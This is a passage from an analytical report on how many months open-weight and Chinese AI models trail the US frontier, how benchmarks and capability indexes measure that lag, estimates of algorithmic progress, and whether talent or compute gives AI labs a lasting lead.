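Researchers also have to decide how to measure the lag when a model's score falls between those of two rival releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) placed Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. K3 was therefore 5.3 months behind the weaker model or 4.4 months behind the stronger one. Both figures are measured to 16 July, when Moonshot announced K3. Measuring to the planned release of the weights would add 11 days.

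These figures describe the past, so they don't show how long a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The same article projected that Moonshot and Zhipu AI would each match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April. If K3.1 Pro does as well on the ECI as on the Progress Index, Moonshot reached that level several weeks earlier than projected.

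### How the lag has changed since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI judges that DeepSeek-V2 caught up with it about 14 months later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the summer of 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds a different history when it uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On that measure, the gap between open and closed models was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 only matched a closed model from 9.8 months earlier. The index uses today's hard tests, which rank old models less reliably because many of those models score close to zero.

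Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged the most capable models by about three months on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it estimated the lag at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Open models may not have fallen further behind, because Epoch AI changed its method. The October estimate averaged the time open models had taken to reach each level of the index. The May estimate used the lag on every day since 1 January, so it included the lag's growth between releases.

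The May estimate also uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these trials. If Epoch AI had instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

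*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) uses different tests for each of three eras, because old tests become too easy to distinguish between new models. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

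Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a halving. The result also depends on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own tests, the original R1 had beaten the full o1 on several benchmarks, but on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 started 12 points behind.

Extending such trends into the future is also risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) fitted a straight line to the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin warned against relying on one index, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model three months behind on the Progress Index.

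The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI gained 8 ECI points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one a month. The best public score then rose from 159 in April to 174 in November, or more than two a month. A four-month lag amounted to about 4 points at the earlier pace and 9 at the later one. These figures are rough because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. For example, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between October 2025 and May 2026.

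### One model, several lags

Government testers have generally found longer lags than the Intelligence Index suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports hacking tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The table compares the lags, in months, that different tests give for the same three models.

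| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*; *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | – | – | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
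| Tests of agents | – | 6 | – | Cloutier and colleagues |
| CAISI's overall measure | About 8 | About 6 | – | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | – | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | 7 or more | Almost 7 | – | AISI |

The two broadest indexes disagree about K3 because they combine tests differently. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts, and in July agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates models, using a formula from educational testing:

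expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (capability − difficulty)</sup>)

A follower can seem to have caught up because the test is too easy. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one with 165 should score 95 percent and one with 170 should score 98 percent. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, the two stronger models should score 50 and 73 percent. An index that accounts for difficulty is less likely to mistake the follower for an equal.

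However, a model can lead at one task and be more than half a year behind at another, which a single score can't show. K3 took first place on a leaderboard where people vote on web pages built by models, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

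Moonshot's choice of tests favoured K3's strengths. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested advanced mathematics or hacking. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary on the release, judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six months.

Estimates of how far open models lag in hacking alone are closer together, but they disagree on the trend. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a version of Epoch AI's index. The tests were different, so open models may not have fallen further behind. But AISI had warned that its result didn't show whether open models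 would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The lag can be just as long in subjects unrelated to security. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI.

### Public and private tests

Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test by training it on similar tasks, and the test questions may also end up in its training text. Private tests are harder to prepare for.

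The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI suspects this too, and says its four-month estimate may be too low as a result. Such tuning would also help explain why open models fell further behind when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index around private questions in October.

But some of the extra lag on private tests may not be real. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own services, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score. Closed labs have also sometimes had an advantage. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath problems. In addition, anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers.

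Even private tests don't always show a long lag. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used results from METR, an independent evaluator that keeps most of its tasks private and measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its estimate comes from fitting trend lines rather than matching individual models.

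### First place among the closed labs

The leading AI models now hold their lead for much less time. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

The margins between rival models are often tiny. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, 0.7 points more than GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks after Gemini. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the Gemini score is 154 to 165, so it's unclear which of the three was best.

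In autumn 2026 first place changed hands about every five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 was the strongest public model on the Progress Index when Anthropic released it on 1 September. By 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 held first place alone with a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored 8 points more than Fable 5.1, which was also the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year.

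Some of these changes are due only to timing. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the first era. If two labs improve at the same pace and take turns releasing models, each release puts a different lab in front, even if neither has learned anything from the other.

Closed labs are still a better test of diffusion than open ones because their compute is more nearly equal. Their scores may be close because know-how spreads quickly between them, or because good teams with plenty of chips keep making the same discoveries. Google's results are harder to explain either way, since Gemini was further behind the leading model for most of the period between February and October despite Google's enormous computing resources. Google may have lacked some of its rivals' methods, or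 it may have put more effort into cheaper models.

### Why a capability lag is not a know-how lag

A follower with fewer chips can trail the leader in capability even if it knows everything the leader knows. Suppose it learns each method on the same day as the leader but has a quarter of the compute. If methods become ten times as compute-efficient each year and neither lab gets more chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 12 × log 4 ÷ log 10 = 7.2 months.

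Something like this may have happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In January 2026 it scored 148 on the ECI, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and, more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 11 times as many. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the time between the two models would explain only a threefold reduction. Moonshot either had more efficient methods than its lag suggests or got the rest of the reduction from distillation, which Epoch AI thinks can cut compute several-fold.

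But more chips don't always mean a shorter lag. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, almost three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro had been. Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute on Ergo, or it may have lacked some of Moonshot's know-how.

While a shortage of chips makes a follower's methods look worse than they are, distillation and tuning to public tests make them look better. *On Kimi K3* describes K3 as "somewhat distilled" and judges its post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pretraining, which is what distillation would produce. It adds that Moonshot ran every benchmark at K3's maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than Fable 5 does in similar tests. K3 outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

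The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of distillation. Closed labs try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a lab training on their outputs would find fewer good examples of hacking. Moonshot may also simply have given hacking less attention.

The calculation also starts from the day a leading lab releases a model, which can be months after the lab has it, as with GPT-4. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 280 days behind Anthropic's internal model, or about nine months instead of six.

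The hidden part of the gap may have grown since then. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If the labs keep such models to themselves, followers will seem to catch up even if their progress doesn't speed up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggested in July that this was the main reason K3 appeared so close. But followers also finish models before releasing them, so adding only the leader's delay to the lag would exaggerate the gap.

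## How much of a model's performance is owed to a company's own methods

Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute is a better way to isolate the effect of a company's methods than measuring a follower's lag in months. At equal compute, a company with better methods should get higher scores, whereas a lag could come from a shortage of either chips or know-how. Mertens and colleagues made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance.

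### How the study separates methods from compute

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted them for lucky guesses. They took most of the scores from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, and estimated each model's compute with a standard formula:

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

They then fitted this equation to the data:

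ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + period + company + model

Here *y* is the score, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent and keeps rising as the score approaches 100. The period term is the progress that all developers shared since the first period (October 2022 to September 2023). The company term is how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute at the same time. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

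The 0.789 means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50 percent would score 69 percent with ten times the compute and 83 percent with a hundred times. The other terms can be converted into the amount of compute they are worth:

compute multiple = 10<sup>effect ÷ 0.789</sup>

Microsoft's company effect, for example, is 1.407, which gives an exponent of 1.78. A small developer would therefore have needed about 60 times (10^1.78) Microsoft's compute to get the same score.

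### Large company effects, but a frontier driven by compute

Between the first period and the last, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The largest company effect, Nvidia's, was equivalent to multiplying it by about 61. Even after allowing for developer, date and compute, an individual model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that gap is probably due to specialisation, since a model tuned for one purpose may do badly on a general test.

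Mertens and colleagues studied what drove progress at the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent. They also compared the first model to score at least 15 percent with the smallest later model that did. The table breaks down both changes by source, in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15 percent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
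|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100 percent of the improvement at the frontier. By the study's estimate, compute explains 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. The headline figure of 80 to 90 percent is based on these estimates.

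A 61-fold company advantage is compatible with this because the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold. On the log-odds scale, a factor of 61 adds 1.4 and a factor of 5,000 adds 2.9. Frontier companies also differed much less from one another than from small developers, so the move from Meta to OpenAI added only 0.3. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two companies with the largest effects, made neither of the best models.

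Companies' own methods mattered more for small models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B did slightly better than Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to that reduction. One reason may be that a lab can try many more ideas on a small model than on one that takes months to train.

Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32 percent of the differences in performance. Differences between companies accounted for 14 to 34 percent, depending on which models Mertens and colleagues included, and shared progress for 3 to 10 percent. They got similar results with a mathematics test, but the gap between individual models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics.

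### Why Microsoft scored 60 and DeepSeek 2

According to the study, DeepSeek used its compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as a small developer, while Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. This is surprising because other labs have adopted DeepSeek's designs and few people regard Microsoft as the leader in training methods.

A company effect includes everything a company does well, not just its algorithms. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, teacher models and engineering among its possible causes. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training text can do. When a large model writes the text for a small one, the formula counts only the small model's compute, so the small model looks extraordinarily efficient. Minitron 4B benefits in the same way, because Nvidia made it by trimming and distilling a larger model.

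The gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek also comes mostly from small models. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately for the major developers' smaller and larger models. Their coefficients imply that Microsoft was about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek among the smaller models but only 1.3 times as efficient among the larger ones.

DeepSeek's figure may also be based on a counting error. The study puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 10<sup>25.8</sup> calculations, which is what the formula gives for 671 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. With 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 18 times less. If Mertens and colleagues counted DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models the same way, they made DeepSeek look inefficient when it is not. Multi-head latent attention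 didn't help DeepSeek's score either, because it mainly saves memory, which isn't part of the formula.

### How reliable the compute figures are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many weights their models have or how many tokens they train them on. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI for 16 models, and they acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain.

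The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high, or OpenAI may have built an inefficient model. The study's coefficients imply that the model got about a quarter as much out of its compute as the equation would predict for an OpenAI model of that period. This explains only part of the −1.3 in the table; the rest arises because Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts. Even if the compute estimate is four times too high, compute still contributed about 2.4 to the improvement of 2.5 at the frontier, far more than any other factor.

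Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without those 16 models and again found that scaling was the main driver. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for Llama 2 70B. This is a difference of 1.8 in log-odds (the paper prints 2.5, apparently carried over from GPT-4.5). They attribute 1.5 of the improvement to compute. If they had counted only the weights V3 uses for each token, compute would have contributed about 0.5, and most of the improvement would have come from something else. This is only a rough estimate, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the other coefficients, but the repeated analysis is weaker evidence for scaling than it seems.

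The company effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also too uncertain to be very useful. OpenAI's central estimate is a multiple of about 10, but the standard error implies a range from about 0.2 to more than 500. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the companies whose secrets matter most. Among the larger models, the estimates for these three companies are within a factor of three of one another. That would fit know-how spreading quickly between them, but the comparison relies on a few models whose compute is estimated.

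The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the formula doesn't include the compute they use while working through a problem. It doesn't count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning either. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, including o1, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

Labs have relied much more on reinforcement learning since March 2025, when the study's data end. GPT-4.5 was the best-performing model in the study's last period, and GPT-5 has since surpassed it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A study of 2026 models might find a larger role for a company's own methods, particularly in post-training.

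### What the study can say about diffusion

The equation gives each company a single effect for the whole two and a half years. Suppose a lab finds a way to halve the compute it needs in January 2024, and all its rivals are using the method by July. For six months the lab's models do better than expected, which mostly increases their individual model effects. After that, everyone's models improve, which increases the period effect. The company effect hardly changes, although the lab had a valuable secret for half a year.

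The size of a company effect doesn't show how long know-how takes to spread. A method that stayed secret would increase the effect, but so would a large budget for data or a preference for small models distilled from big ones. A rival might know exactly how Microsoft trained Phi and still choose to spend its compute on something else.

Mertens and colleagues say that the spread of know-how is beyond the scope of their paper, but suggest it may be slower than people often assume because a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary. The lasting differences between major companies and small developers support this, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI can keep a method from Anthropic.

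The period effect was 0.70 for models released between October 2023 and June 2024, and 0.69 for those released later. Taken literally, this means shared methods improved greatly at first and then stopped improving. The apparent halt more likely comes from the makeup of the leaderboard, where 770 models derive from only 211 base models. If someone fine-tunes an old base model and uploads the result in 2025, it counts as a 2025 model in the study even though nearly all its training happened earlier.

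### How fast methods improve

A 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 19 months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last is about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the best-known estimate of how fast methods improve, about threefold a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper in which researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, but that better methods had contributed less than the growth of compute over the decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year.

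*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first measures how much capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. It then attributes any progress at the frontier that extra compute can't explain to better methods. The result depends heavily on the family used, with estimates of fourfold a year from Llama 2 and twentyfold a year from Llama 3.1.

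*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. This rate is the most relevant one for followers, who want to reach a level that someone else has already reached. It includes the benefits of post-training.

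*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested known methods in new experiments and extrapolated the gains to larger models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates and gave priority to one that measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
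|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 | Catching up with a known level, 2023 to 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | – | Pretraining methods, mostly without data, 2012 to 2023 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | Mainly running a model |
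| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, a personal best guess |

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most of these estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But prices also depend on cheaper chips and on how much profit companies seek, so this figure doesn't measure know-how alone.

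### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which amounts to assuming that know-how spreads instantly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explained how this could distort the result. If labs with better methods use less training text, a comparison between labs will make extra text look less useful than it is, and the study's equation will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If labs with better methods use more text, the error goes the other way.

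Whitfill compared the study's estimate of how strongly extra text improves a model, an exponent of about 0.04, with the 0.37 found in controlled experiments. On the simplest reading, the study overstated the growth rate by a factor of nine, and the true rate would be about 13 percent a year rather than threefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the two figures could differ for many other reasons. But Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later wrote for Epoch AI that it was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

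Estimates that track the most efficient model at each level, like MIRI's, have few data points. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. The gap probably came from differences in the two companies' methods, or in how they divided their compute between pretraining and post-training, rather than from a month of progress. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

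Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the field has discovered as many useful methods as the 2024 study's 22,000-fold total suggests. Most of the changes they tested on small models improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so moving from an older design to a modern transformer with all the improvements was equivalent to using 7.9 times the compute, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. A lab that measures the gain from each of its secret methods separately and then combines them could overestimate its lead in the same way.

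The team could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule, both of which give larger gains in larger training runs. Google and DeepMind had published both, so the largest known gains in this period came from methods any lab could read about. The remaining 6.5-fold difference from the 2024 total could be due to better data, errors in extrapolating from small experiments, or methods the team didn't test, which might include unpublished ones.

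Better data may explain much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separately tested improvements in data and model design from 2019 to 2025. The older dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one used a trained filter to select the most useful text from the whole web. Data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han caution against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

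Labs also buy data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, put the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big AI labs. Improving models this way would increase a lab's company effect in a study like that of Mertens and colleagues, but a rival with enough money could hire the same suppliers without learning the lab's methods.

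*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the most sceptical case. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, it looks at nanochat, a small public project that matched GPT-2 seven years later at a six-hundredth of the cost. That saving could plausibly be broken down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. The breakdown is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model.

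Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year is much higher. The same essay quotes him as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute, many of them improving efficiency about 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a few 10-fold. The essay suggests that some gains may be counted twice. If a lab buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent, engineers may restore it to 60 and record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods. An outsider would already have counted the extra chips and would see no gain in efficiency over the original 60 percent.

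Amodei can see unpublished methods and internal test results that outsiders can't, so the higher figure could still be right. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so the companies would be less likely to mistake the growing benefits of old methods for new discoveries. Davidson has asked them to publish the measurements.

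## Does fast diffusion make talent a brief advantage and compute a lasting one?

If rivals learn a lab's methods within months, what the lab already knows can't keep it ahead for long. More chips could keep it ahead for longer, because many labs can use the same method at once but only one can use a given chip. Some people therefore expect talent to give a lab a brief advantage and compute a lasting one. This is probably right when a frontier lab competes with a lab that has a tenth of its compute. It is much less certain among the leading American labs, which seem to differ in compute by less than a factor of three.

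### The argument and who makes it

The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals learn a lab's new methods within months.
2. The lead that exceptional researchers give a lab consists of those methods, so it disappears when rivals learn them.
3. Among labs with similar methods, the one with the most compute builds the best model.
4. Rivals can't copy chips, and they need a long time to acquire as many.

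Anson Ho defends part of this view in the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Ho thinks neither better ideas nor copying is likely to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Mertens and colleagues think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. But they suspect know-how spreads more slowly than people assume, so their view of compute doesn't depend on fast diffusion.

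Captain Kyle Dotterrer gives the fullest version of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Dotterrer expects a brilliant insight to become public within months wherever it originates, which makes researchers less valuable as sources of exclusive breakthroughs. Dotterrer thinks engineers who adapt models to an organisation's needs remain valuable because much of their knowledge is tacit. The essay is mainly about armies.

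### What a lead in methods is worth

If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year and rivals learn them *L* months after the leader does, the leader is *g*<sup>*L*/12</sup> times as efficient as its rivals. Nobody has measured this know-how lag directly, so the table uses three stand-ins. Buck guessed that inside information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead, Epoch AI put the capability lag of open models at four months, and firms in Mansfield's survey learned the details of a rival's product within about a year.

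| Know-how lag | Edge if methods improve threefold a year | Edge if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.26 | 1.62 |
| 4 months | 1.44 | 2.15 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |

To offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, a lab would need to stay about 25 months ahead in methods at the threefold rate, or 12 months ahead at the tenfold rate. These figures apply only if all the lab's progress stays secret. If half the progress (on a logarithmic scale) became public immediately, a 12-month lead at the threefold rate would offset a 1.7-fold compute disadvantage instead of a threefold one.

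Aschenbrenner disagreed with ranking compute above talent. He predicted in Situational Awareness that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a lab would need about 50 months of progress that its rivals don't share to match a cluster 100 times as large.

Progress isn't steady, though, and one breakthrough can be worth years of ordinary improvements. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. OpenAI may therefore have briefly had an advantage as large as the gap between rich and poor labs. That advantage didn't last, because DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within about five months of o1-preview.

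Smaller advantages can still matter when labs have similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last two columns show how large a lead in methods each lab would need to offset OpenAI's larger supply.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | Lead needed at threefold a year | Lead needed at tenfold a year |
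|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1 month | Half a month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 4 months | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6 months | 3 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 11 months | 5 months |

The estimates are rough. DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, and all five include chips used to serve customers. But if the know-how lag is around four months, better researchers could plausibly determine which of these labs leads.

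### A lasting lead made of short-lived secrets

The second premise could be wrong because the same researchers may keep finding new methods. Suppose a lab discovers one method a month, each of which makes training 10 percent more efficient, and rivals learn each method after four months. After the first few months, the lab always has four methods its rivals lack, which together make its training 1.1<sup>4</sup> = 1.46 times as efficient as theirs. The lab could keep this 46 percent advantage for years, even though each method stays secret for only four months.

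The lab in this example is always losing its secrets, and its researchers replace them with new discoveries. If they stop making discoveries, the lab's edge disappears in four months, and if they move to a rival and keep making them there, the rival soon has the edge. Dotterrer similarly describes advantage in AI as "tempo" instead of a stockpile, but means how quickly an army puts available ideas to use.

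A talent advantage therefore lasts as long as the lab can keep its unusually productive people, which can be hard. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. But a lab with many good researchers can lose a few and still make discoveries faster than its rivals.

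A lab also has to keep adding compute to hold a lead in it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If a lab had ten times as much compute as its rivals and stopped adding more, rivals that quadrupled theirs every year would catch up in about 20 months.

Labs can also change rank in compute spending even if none of them cuts back. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on compute in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI about three years after 2025.

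### If AI speeds up research

A lead of a given length is worth more when methods improve faster. If AI raised the pace of progress from threefold to tenfold a year, a four-month lead would be equivalent to having 2.15 times as much compute, up from 1.44 times, and a one-year lead would offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

Researchers seem to be relying more on AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures usage, and the researchers' discoveries may not have sped up nearly as much.

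AI could also help rivals catch up sooner, since an agent that can invent a method can probably also help reconstruct one from a vague description. If methods improved tenfold a year but the know-how lag fell from four months to two, the leader's edge would be a factor of 1.47, almost the same as at the slower pace. The edge grows only if AI speeds up discovery more than copying.

Ho expects faster research to favour the labs with the most compute, because they can run more copies of the best models to do research. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Talent and compute would also become harder to separate, since a lab could do more research by adding chips.

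### Whom copying helps

Even if know-how spread instantly, a lab with fewer chips could still be behind. According to Epoch AI, copying helps such a lab close the gap only if it raises that lab's efficiency more than it raises the efficiency of a lab with more compute.

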